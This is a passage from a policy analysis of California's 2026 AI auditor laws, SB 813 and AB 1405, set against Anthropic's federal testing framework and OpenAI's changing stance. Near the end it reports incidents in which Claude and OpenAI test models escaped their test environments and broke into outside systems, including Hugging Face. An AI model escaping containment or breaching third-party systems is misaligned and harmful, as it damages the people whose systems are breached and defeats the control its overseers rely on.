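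SB 813 is mainly about technical assessments, although its definitions describe compliance audits. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. But the state designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing risk, and under a clause near the end of the law, an IVO does not have to conduct compliance audits. An organization that only tests models for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify as an IVO, though the agency may have to state this in its rules.

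CIO Dive noted that companies could already hire outsiders to test their models before SB 813 passed. The law adds a state designation that shows buyers which testers California considers competent. Developers don't have to use a designated tester, although headlines described California as "requiring" audits. The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers legal protection in court for using a certifier, but the final law offers them little reward for using an IVO.

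### What AB 1405 requires

Bauer-Kahan's bill changed less in purpose than McNerney's, but its scope changed considerably. In its April 2025 version, *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (California Legislature, 2025) would have applied only to audits required by state statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out in July 2025 that no statute yet required such audits, so the state would have been enrolling auditors for work that nobody had to commission. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, the same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee cut the audit clause from SB 53.

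The bill came out of committee a year later, and on August 25, 2026, the Senate rewrote most of it. The rules now apply to any covered AI audit, whether or not a law requires it. If Anthropic chose to pay an outsider to check that it was complying with SB 53, the outsider would have to follow AB 1405. AB 1405 probably also applies to the child-safety audits of companion chatbots that Newsom made mandatory on September 10, because they also check compliance with state law. A test that only measures what a model can do seems to fall outside the definition. In practice, the two could be hard to tell apart, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which include commitments to run tests.

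The final text is in sections 11549.80 to 11549.86 of the Government Code. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, two years later than Bauer-Kahan first proposed. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must give the agency their contact details, their certifications and a list of the California laws they audit under. They must also submit a standard operating procedure naming the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes all of this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, according to the text on CalMatters.

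Registration is much easier to get than an accountant's license. The law requires no examination and lists no grounds on which the agency could refuse an applicant. Once registered, an auditor must staff each audit with people who together have the skills to do it competently, and the agency may add professional standards of its own.

The duties of independence are more specific than those in SB 813. A registered auditor:

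- may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one
- may not audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the same client
- may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit

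Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on its audit. Until August 2026, the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before joining the client. Under the final law, an auditor can start work for the company right after signing a favorable report, provided that the two did not discuss the job during the audit. The longer wait would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer, but it would also have made auditing less attractive to people with rare skills, whom developers are keen to hire.

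At the end of an audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report on the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. In it, the auditor must state whether the client followed its internal safety standards, so far as the audit covered them, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. The auditor must also disclose the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access or information. This may be the law's most useful requirement, because AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but if a developer withholds documents and that leaves a material gap, the auditor must report it. The client is the only party that has to receive the report, and it can choose whether to publish it. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to publish a summary of the findings.

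If a registered auditor breaks these rules, the agency can remove it from the register, after written notice and a chance to correct the violation, and can refer it to the attorney general or another authority. The law sets no fines, and these penalties apply only to registered auditors. Someone who sells audits without registering would be breaking the law, but the state would have to use other statutes to punish them.

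The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they follow their profession's standards and their report covers the required subjects. The agency refers any violation by an accountant in good standing to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its usual procedures. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, and it gives accounting firms an advantage over newer AI specialists, who must work under untested rules.

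The fees could widen that advantage. Before the August rewrite, the agency expected the program to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The agency may not charge auditors more than the reasonable cost of running the program, but few auditors would share that cost. If 50 registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. The legislature could keep fees lower by paying part of the cost from the state's general fund.

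### An example: a $2 million assessment

Suppose that in 2029 a developer agrees to pay an IVO $2 million to assess the risks of a new model. SB 813 allows this if $2 million is a reasonable market rate. If similar assessments cost $500,000, the agency might question the extra $1.5 million. But if there are only a few IVOs, there may be no market rate to compare it with.

An IVO may not accept a contract that pays $1.5 million on delivery and another $500,000 if the IVO finds the model's risk acceptable, because part of the fee depends on the result. A much smaller bonus would also break the rule, as would a bonus for finding fault, but a bonus for finishing on time appears to be allowed. An IVO that accepted a prohibited bonus would risk suspension or the loss of its designation, while the developer that offered it would face no penalty under SB 813.

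If the IVO also agrees to check whether the developer is complying with SB 53, that part of the job is a covered AI audit. Even though the IVO is designated under SB 813, it must also be on the AB 1405 register for this work and write a report that meets AB 1405's requirements.

The developer could also hire nobody and still train, release and sell the model in California without penalty under either of the two laws. Under SB 53 it would have to disclose that it had used no outside evaluators. If it were large enough to fall under the Illinois law, it would still need a compliance auditor there.

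Finally, if the developer did pay for the assessment and someone the model later injured sues, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the first 2025 draft, a certificate would have won the developer the case. Under the current text, the developer can offer the assessment as evidence that it was careful, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The assessment would carry little weight if the IVO had tested for biological weapons and the injury came from bad medical advice. If the IVO had warned of the danger that caused the injury and the developer had released the model anyway, the assessment would help the injured person more than the developer.

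The clause covers audits performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter". That wording made more sense in July, when McNerney added the clause and a commission was going to publish standards. The agency now only has to identify existing standards and consider them while it develops its criteria. It does not have to publish a list of the ones it approves, so lawyers may argue over whether a particular assessment followed an identified standard. A developer that hired no auditor is in a somewhat clearer position, because failing to comply with a standard does not by itself make it liable under SB 813.

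### The opposition to AB 1405

The trade associations had been arguing against AB 1405 since 2025. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It was worried about bills that would require audits of private companies, and it preferred impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves.

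Committee staff replied in April 2025 that plenty of AI auditors already existed. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools, and firms such as Holistic AI and Babl had emerged to conduct them. The staff also cited a KPMG survey in which 91 percent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG sells audits, so the survey is weak evidence. The hiring-tool auditors are better evidence, but checking hiring software for bias requires different skills from testing whether a frontier model can help build a weapon.

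The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar complaint in the joint letter that called the auditing field "virtually non-existent". The letter also said that for companies and courts to rely on auditors, the auditors would need to be independent, have a duty to keep their clients' information confidential, and face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct. There would also need to be clear standards for judging their reports.

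Measured against that list, the final version of AB 1405 does fairly well on independence and adds some consequences for misconduct, though no fines. It does poorly on standards, because auditors must follow recognized ones only where they exist. It also gives the groups less on confidentiality than the 2025 drafts, which would have let auditors disclose a client's information only in a few situations, such as under a subpoena. The August rewrite dropped those limits, so unless the agency adds a rule, developers will have to protect their secrets by contract or hire an accountant whose professional code already covers confidentiality. The rewrite also dropped an express ban on knowingly making false statements in an audit report, although an auditor who did so would presumably still violate the duty to exercise objective judgment.

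The same coalition objected to the bill's protections for whistleblowers at audit firms, arguing that federal and state law already protected these employees and that a second set of rules would cause confusion. Bauer-Kahan kept the protections. An auditor may not stop employees from reporting its violations to the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the new register, or retaliate against those who do.

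By August 2026 the Business Software Alliance was arguing that different risks call for different remedies, and that creating a general framework for auditors "risks predetermining" the solution before legislators had identified the problem. A year earlier it had listed the lack of rules for auditors among its reasons for opposing audits, and now it opposed the bill that would supply them. The two positions are compatible if its real objection is to mandatory audits, an objection it had never hidden. But this is evidence against the committee staff's theory that a lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle to audit mandates in California, because at least one opponent gave a different reason once the rules were on their way.

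The Senate's August 25 list of opponents still included the Alliance and all four signatories of the joint letter. The list has the same date as the final amendments, so it may not reflect the groups' views on those changes.

### The votes and the signing

Both bills passed on August 30, 2026. The Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 to 6, and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes with no votes against. LegiScan lists the Senate vote as 39–0 in its roll call and 37–0 in its bill history. Seven senators had voted against the January version, which would have set up a commission and had IVOs certify models.

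AB 1405 met more opposition in the Senate, which passed it 29–10. The Assembly agreed to the final text 60–6. At least some of the senators who opposed AB 1405 must have voted for SB 813 on the same day. They may have objected more to a bill that stops unregistered people from selling audits than to one that lets auditors apply for a designation, although the votes alone do not show their reasons.

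Newsom signed both bills on September 9. Anthropic had already endorsed them, and OpenAI did so that day. Sen. Jerry McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. He also said SB 813 put into law one of the main recommendations of the expert group Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to his office.

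The two signed laws set requirements for AI auditors but don't specify how safe a model has to be. Richard Ramos reported that the governor's office described them as the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits and assessments of AI. That description fit SB 813 better in July, when the bill still told a commission to write standards for judging AI systems. The laws also weren't the first state rules for AI auditors. Two months earlier, Illinois had enacted a law requiring auditors of frontier developers to be competent and financially independent.

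## June to September 2026: Anthropic calls for mandatory testing and endorses the bills

Two months before Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger rules. His June 10, 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the most capable AI models to cars, drugs and airplanes, which can kill many people if they are badly designed. He wanted AI to be regulated the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates new airliners, which it must certify before they can carry passengers. Developers would have to put their models through technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

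Along with the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a detailed proposal mainly for the US federal government. Quartz (2026) described it as a call for Congress to require independent safety tests.

### Why Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei wrote, Anthropic expected that AI might one day escape human control or help someone make biological weapons, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law passed then could have kept developers busy with pointless requirements while missing the serious risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. When a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, he argued, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of its compliance effort. Laws are much harder to change than a company's own rules.

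Amodei gave this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047 and for Anthropic's later support of laws that required disclosure. He lists the Illinois act, SB 315, among those transparency laws, even though it also requires a yearly compliance audit. He may have seen the audit as a check on what developers disclose, and so as part of transparency. He was now asking for outsiders to test the models themselves.

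Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had changed the situation by showing that frontier AI posed real cybersecurity risks that could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. This answers the 2024 objection well for cyberattacks, because developers now know what the danger looks like, but less well for the other risks. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". If the form of these risks is still uncertain, mandatory tests for them could waste effort, as he had feared. But he also pointed out that Congress can take several years to act, and he thought AI was improving too quickly for legislators to wait until every risk was clear.

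Anthropic had already compared AI with other dangerous products in its March 2024 essay on third-party testing, noting that food, medicine, automobiles and aerospace all have safety standards and testing regimes. At that time it wanted companies to have an initial period of practice runs, but Amodei no longer asked for one.

He left open who would do the testing. A government agency could do it, as the FAA does, or the government could authorize private organizations to do it and inspect them, an approach he called "regulatory markets". The draft of SB 813 then before the legislature was close to the second option, since it would have had a state commission designate private organizations to certify models.

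On June 12, two days after the essay, the US Department of Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required the company to suspend foreign users' access, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government lifted these export controls by early July, after Anthropic added safeguards. Amodei had asked for a different power, which officials could use only for four specific risks, in light of an outside assessment, and with protection against political favoritism. The restrictions gave Anthropic a practical reason to want a defined procedure, though they cannot have prompted the framework, which came out earlier.

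### What the framework would require

The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Illinois's computing threshold is ten times higher. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that trains powerful models but sells little.

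Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on the four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The report would also cover any model used only internally that was substantially riskier than the ones on sale. Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would have to begin regularly hiring at least one qualified outsider to assess the same risks. Anthropic admitted that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", so the deadline was ambitious. Illinois gave developers about a year and a half to prepare for a simpler kind of audit. Anthropic did not define "regularly", but the assessments would probably follow the same six-month cycle because the evaluator has to review the latest risk report.

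The evaluator would receive unredacted versions of the risk report and of the system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. It would also get access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review covering four points:

- whether the risk report contains enough information
- whether its analysis is rigorous
- whether the redactions in the public version are appropriate, and how much they matter
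- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, above all about the level of risk

The third point is useful because the public cannot judge a redaction without knowing what it hides. Evaluators would not be free to copy, keep or disclose confidential details such as a model's size, cost or architecture. Otherwise, developers generally could not restrict what evaluators published, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer publishes the auditor's report and chooses what to redact.

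Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, already covered some of this. It provides for external review of the company's risk reports, including how to select reviewers and when to give them access. A federal law would impose a similar duty on Anthropic's competitors.

### Keeping evaluators independent

An evaluator would count as independent if it had no financial interest in the developer and the people involved in the review had no major conflicts of interest. This clearly excludes an evaluator that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether a fee counts as a financial interest. If it did, no developer could pay its own evaluator, even though the basic rule has the developer engage one.

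Anthropic suggested several ways to make evaluators less financially dependent on the developers they assess. The government could fund evaluators, or developers could pay into a common fund. An evaluator that criticized one developer would still be paid from the fund, so it would have less to lose. A licensing system could require evaluators to certify their independence and disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats. Evaluators' staff could also be required to wait before taking jobs with developers.

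Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It proposed that government agencies rate evaluators, for example on the rigor of their published reasoning, and perhaps assign the highly rated ones to developers at random. It said a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

Anthropic supported these ideas less firmly than the duty to hire an evaluator. It recommended "exploring" a licensing system and listed pooled funding among the safeguards a law "could" include. A law that followed only the firm recommendations could still let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

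### Self-certification and the power to block a model

In the framework, Anthropic asked the federal government for technical assessments but not for the compliance audits it had supported in Illinois. Each developer would instead certify once a year that it had followed its own safety framework, and would face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation. An evaluator studying the risks might notice that a developer had not followed its safety framework, but no outsider would routinely check the certification.

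It was also less definite than Amodei about blocking releases. He wrote that the government should have this power, whereas the framework offers a menu of options and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Under one option, an agency could act only if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or not disinterested enough
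- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go to court to take any of these steps.

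Under this option, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. Suppose a qualified evaluator examined a model thoroughly and found its cyber risk acceptable, but the agency's experts believed the model could bring down a power grid. If the paperwork was in order, the agency would have no grounds to intervene. This restriction protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it makes the evaluator's opinion decisive, which makes it important who picks the evaluator.

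This falls well short of the FAA's approach, which keeps an airliner on the ground until the agency certifies it. Under the framework, a developer could release a model between two risk reports with only its own system card, and the outside evaluator might not examine the model until months later.

### The endorsement in August

Politico reported in August that Anthropic had endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The Gizmodo article doesn't give the exact date of the endorsement or any reason for it. Anthropic had published its reasoning on SB 1047 and SB 53, but no similar letter or statement on the 2026 bills appears to be publicly available.

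The date of Anthropic's endorsement matters because both bills changed so much in August. Until August 24, SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. If Anthropic endorsed that version, it had become more comfortable with state power over private auditors than it was in 2024, when it worried about the Government Operations Agency issuing binding requirements for them. If it waited until the last week of August, it endorsed only a procedure for designating IVOs. Gizmodo's report doesn't show which version Anthropic endorsed, because it still described SB 813 as creating the commission more than two weeks after McNerney had deleted it.

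The endorsement probably did not decide the fate of SB 813. The bill had won comfortable majorities at every earlier vote, including 11–3 in an Assembly committee on August 13, according to LegiScan. But the endorsement did make it harder to predict who would support the bill and who would oppose it. In July its supporters were mostly AI safety groups and its opponents were tech trade associations, according to the staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. After August, legislators knew that one of the leading AI developers disagreed with the trade associations.

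Anthropic's general policy suggests two reasons for its support. The first is the shortage of evaluators. The framework calls for standards for evaluators and help for new organizations to become evaluators, and the California bills could contribute to both. The second is Anthropic's view that states should keep full authority to legislate until Congress passes a law at least as strict as the strongest measures in the framework. It opposed any weaker federal law that would override the states. By contrast, the Business Software Alliance objected that the bills would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

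The framework also fits the final SB 813 better than it fits the bill's first drafts. Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal regime should not give a developer immunity, or even a presumption against liability, under state law. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 offered developers such protection, but the signed law does not. The change may have made the bill easier for Anthropic to support, but this reason, like the other two, is an inference from what the company wrote about federal law in June.

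### The statement at the signing

Around the time Newsom signed the bills, Anthropic cited its history of creating safeguards in a statement to Politico. In the part Gizmodo quotes, the company also said it wanted the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models".

"Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors to hold back their products. "Verifiable" suggests that someone would check whether each company kept the agreement. An outside auditor could do this without revealing one company's secrets to another, and this possible role for auditors is the statement's closest connection to the two bills. An IVO might be qualified to do this, but neither law provides for an agreement on pacing or protects companies that make one.

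The statement may have had more to do with Jacob Coxon than with auditors. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. When Politico asked Newsom about Coxon's concerns, he said "recent incidents" had reinforced the case for meaningful safeguards and called on the federal government to regulate. Sen. Jerry McNerney said in his office's press release on the signing that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity.

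Coxon's resignation made the signing bigger news, but it came too late to explain Anthropic's endorsement or the votes of August 30. Earlier, starting on July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Evaluators sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which leaves only the test environment to contain it. A configuration error in a third party's environment had left internet access open, and Claude found and used it, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of containment.

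These incidents strengthen the case for testing models, but they also show that outside testing can cause harm. A law that requires developers to give outsiders powerful models increases the number of places where containment can fail. Anthropic had accounted for this risk in June by proposing that evaluators with sensitive access maintain security in proportion to the damage a failure could cause.

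### How much of the framework the California laws contain

SB 813 and AB 1405 overlap with the framework mainly on evaluators. The bills impose almost none of the duties that Anthropic wanted for developers.

| | Anthropic's framework | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an evaluator | Yes, within six months of enactment | None |
| Access | Unredacted reports, the most capable models, answers to questions | No right of access, but a registered auditor must report material gaps |
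| Publication | The evaluator publishes its review | The client may keep the audit report private |
| Qualifications | Published standards and possibly a license | Optional designation for IVOs, compulsory registration for compliance auditors |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest in the developer, possibly a waiting period before joining it | No relationship likely to impair independence, no waiting period after an audit |
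| Money | Possibly government or pooled funding | The client pays |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer's, or possibly random assignment | The developer's |
| Evaluators' security | In proportion to the possible harm | An IVO can lose its designation over cybersecurity lapses |
| Unsafe models | Several options for fines and limits on release | No power over models |

The laws come closest to Anthropic's demands in their rules on auditor qualifications, but they meet those demands only partly. Designation as an IVO is optional. Registration under AB 1405 is closer to a license, but it applies only to compliance audits, and Anthropic's framework would largely let developers certify their own compliance. California's stricter rules therefore apply to a kind of audit that Anthropic had not asked Congress to require.

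In June, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced that registered auditors would have to meet clear standards for "financial independence". The final laws fall short of that expectation, because an auditor may still depend on one client for much of its income. Pooled funding would have addressed this dependence more directly.

The timetables also differ. If Congress had enacted the framework on January 1, 2027, developers would have needed evaluators by July 1. California has until January 1, 2028, to settle its criteria for IVOs, and the register of auditors may not open until a year later. On Anthropic's schedule, the first evaluators would have started work without help from California's laws.

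The Massachusetts proposal for outside assessments every four months was much closer to Anthropic's framework. In early September, The Information reported that Anthropic had split from Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Anthropic presumably supported it, since it includes the framework's central demand on an even tighter schedule. If so, that support is better evidence than Anthropic's endorsement in California that the company would accept a state law requiring outsiders to test its models.

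## July to September 9, 2026: OpenAI reconsiders and endorses the bills

OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, the day Newsom signed them and at least two weeks after Anthropic had backed AB 1405. A Senate analysis that CalMatters reproduces lists Anthropic among AB 1405's supporters on August 25 and OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. By the time OpenAI endorsed the bills, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had spent months explaining why the company was backing state rules when it wanted federal ones, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems.

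### Reverse federalism

In 2025, OpenAI was still trying to keep the states out of AI regulation. In a LinkedIn post that year, Lehane wrote approvingly that proposals for a federal moratorium on state AI laws reflected "how seriously Congress is taking this issue" (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposed state AI laws. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom proposed an exemption for companies that had signed federal or European commitments.

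By the spring of 2026, the technology industry had lobbied Congress for nearly a year without getting it to block state AI laws, while state legislatures considered hundreds of AI bills and passed dozens. In an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, published in May, Lehane said OpenAI was instead trying to get several large states to copy one another's AI laws, so that the shared rules would in practice apply nationwide. He called this reverse federalism.

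Under the plan, a few large states first pass nearly identical laws. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to meet those requirements even if other states don't adopt them. Congress then turns the shared requirements into federal law, which should be easier once the biggest companies comply and the biggest states agree. California and New York had passed such laws by the time of the interview, and Lehane named Illinois as the next target. In June, OpenAI made the idea the first part of its proposal for a federal law, which *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) summarizes as building on "the emerging consensus reflected in state frontier safety laws".

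Lehane took the model from data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and technology lobbyists won nearly identical laws in one state after another. Many privacy advocates thought those laws favored the industry, mainly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because government oversight "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology".

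He said OpenAI had turned to the states because California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. By taking part, OpenAI could get them to adopt the standards it had first sought from Congress. By his account, OpenAI still wanted a single set of rules for the whole country, as it had since 2025, but was now seeking them through the states.

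Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was not persuaded by the label. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote in August. He also accused OpenAI of having worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But he admitted he was surprised that OpenAI had endorsed a bill requiring audits in Illinois, where he would have expected it to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He thought this looked like "a deliberate reset". OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 over his work on SB 53, so he had little reason to flatter the company, and his concession is fairly good evidence that its position on audits had changed by May.

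The strategy also gave OpenAI grounds for opposing state laws that added requirements of their own, because its aim was for states to mirror one another. In his July 15 post, Lehane accepted that legislators sometimes add provisions to win votes, but he warned that without discipline this would lead to "policy creep and a patchwork of state laws". He wanted states to stick to the three core elements he had listed, which included independent audits, but said they should keep experimenting with youth protection.

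SB 813 did not fit this plan well, so readers of the July post would have expected OpenAI not to support it. The July version of the bill would have created a state commission to write California's own AI safety standards, and its IVOs were to specialize in the kind of technical judgment that Lehane wanted to keep in Washington. AB 1405 fit better because it dealt with auditors who check compliance, and Lehane had just listed independent audits among the things every state should have.

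### The Hugging Face incident

In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its disclosure rules did not cover this one. OpenAI made the incident public itself. If it had not, Hugging Face would have had to find out on its own. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such break-ins by their agents.

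That month, OpenAI also slowed the development of Astra, its next major model, because of what it considered a critical cybersecurity risk. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterward while smaller work continued. OpenAI released Astra in early September as GPT-6 Astra.

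Pranav Dixit of Business Insider read the pause cynically, pointing out that OpenAI could advertise how dangerously capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. He may be right, but the break-in itself was bad publicity, because it showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its models during a test and that another company had been harmed as a result.

### The request to strengthen SB 53

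On Friday, August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to change SB 53. The law, it wrote, should "be amended to expand safeguards", a phrase that Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also picked out. No other major developer had yet asked for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted two additions:

- developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models were still in training or evaluation
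- developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around the company's internal controls

Both proposals addressed the damage that unreleased models had caused in July. Calvin welcomed the request because much AI regulation takes effect only when a company puts a product on the market. He wrote that policymakers were still new to the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped.

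However, OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Under that wording, a model that broke into a hospital's network and shut down its computers without reading any files might not count. By September 9, Lehane was making a related proposal with a broader description, which would cover the hospital shutdown. He wanted developers to promptly notify in writing any organization whose security controls their models had circumvented without permission, if the models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

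Neither August proposal involved an outside auditor. The developer would do the monitoring and strengthen its own security. An outsider could check whether it had done so, but OpenAI did not ask California for that, even though the legislature was then deciding on two bills about auditors.

The request came ten days before the legislature's last votes of the session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the amendments through in time. Newsom's office and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, did not respond to Politico's questions about the request. On September 9, Lehane still said companies "should be required" to follow the notice rule.

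OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, and Calvin found its references to having supported the law "a little funny". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

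### The four reasons in the September 9 post

OpenAI announced its endorsements in a long post about AI policy, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The post set out a plan to work for mandatory federal rules, support state laws until Congress passed those rules, develop voluntary standards with other companies, and seek compatible rules abroad. OpenAI endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills as part of its support for state laws. The post showed a clearer reversal in OpenAI's attitude to the states than in its federal policy, because the company had been asking for federal regulation since 2024 and had published a detailed blueprint in June. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), which treated the post as a reversal, overstates the change in federal policy.

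Lehane gave four reasons for acting now, and they do not all support the California bills equally well.

The only reason Lehane tied directly to OpenAI's change of mind about the bills was a jump in AI capabilities. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and was now supporting them "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". As evidence, he cited Astra and OpenAI's finding that AI agents could perform some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human direction. He wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet, but that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" about the prospect.

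Faster progress is a good reason to want outside assessments soon, but the main deadlines in the two auditor bills fall in 2028 and 2029. If Lehane was right that there was little time to establish safeguards, much of that time could pass before either law had any practical effect.

Lehane did not mention that SB 813 had also changed. The bill lost its standards-writing commission in late August, so the version OpenAI endorsed could no longer give California safety standards that conflicted with those of other states, the kind of conflict Lehane had warned about in July. OpenAI may have reconsidered because AI had become more capable, because the bill had become milder, or both. The public record does not show which mattered more.

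**Inaction in Congress.** Lehane wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. He urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned, although in August he had told the Guardian that he expected one in the first part of 2027. The lack of a federal law explains why OpenAI would accept state rules as a substitute, but it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI's position changed after 2024. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law then either, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that federal rules were needed.

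Lehane hoped California's rules could become the starting point for assessing AI models across the country. This reason applies specifically to SB 813, and of the reasons in the post, it fits either auditor bill most closely. An organization that California designates as an IVO could also work for clients in other states, and Congress or a federal agency could borrow the state's criteria.

Lehane argued that technical leadership would count for little if people and institutions did not trust AI enough to use it, so widespread adoption depended partly on strong safeguards. He also wrote that frontier companies largely set their own rules for managing the biggest risks, and that democratic standards and independent verification should replace this arrangement. OpenAI has a commercial interest in public trust, which makes it more believable that this reason motivated the company. But outside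 audits can reassure the public only if people learn the results, and neither auditor bill requires anyone to publish them.

Lehane's tone had also changed since July, and he now wanted "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He still encouraged states to adopt common safeguards, but added that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". This position allowed OpenAI to endorse a law that no other state had passed.

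### What OpenAI wrote about SB 813 and AB 1405

OpenAI supported SB 813, but Lehane wrote that the company preferred independent technical assessments "to be required at the federal level". He said federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Without federal action, he added, California could help set "the rules of the road" for a national system.

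SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an assessor, so in asking Congress for "required" assessments, OpenAI was seeking a stronger duty than the one it was endorsing in Sacramento. It preferred that Congress, rather than the states, impose that duty. A company could use such a preference to delay regulation by always favoring the legislature least likely to act. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit mandate counts against that suspicion for compliance audits, but it had not endorsed any state law requiring technical assessments.

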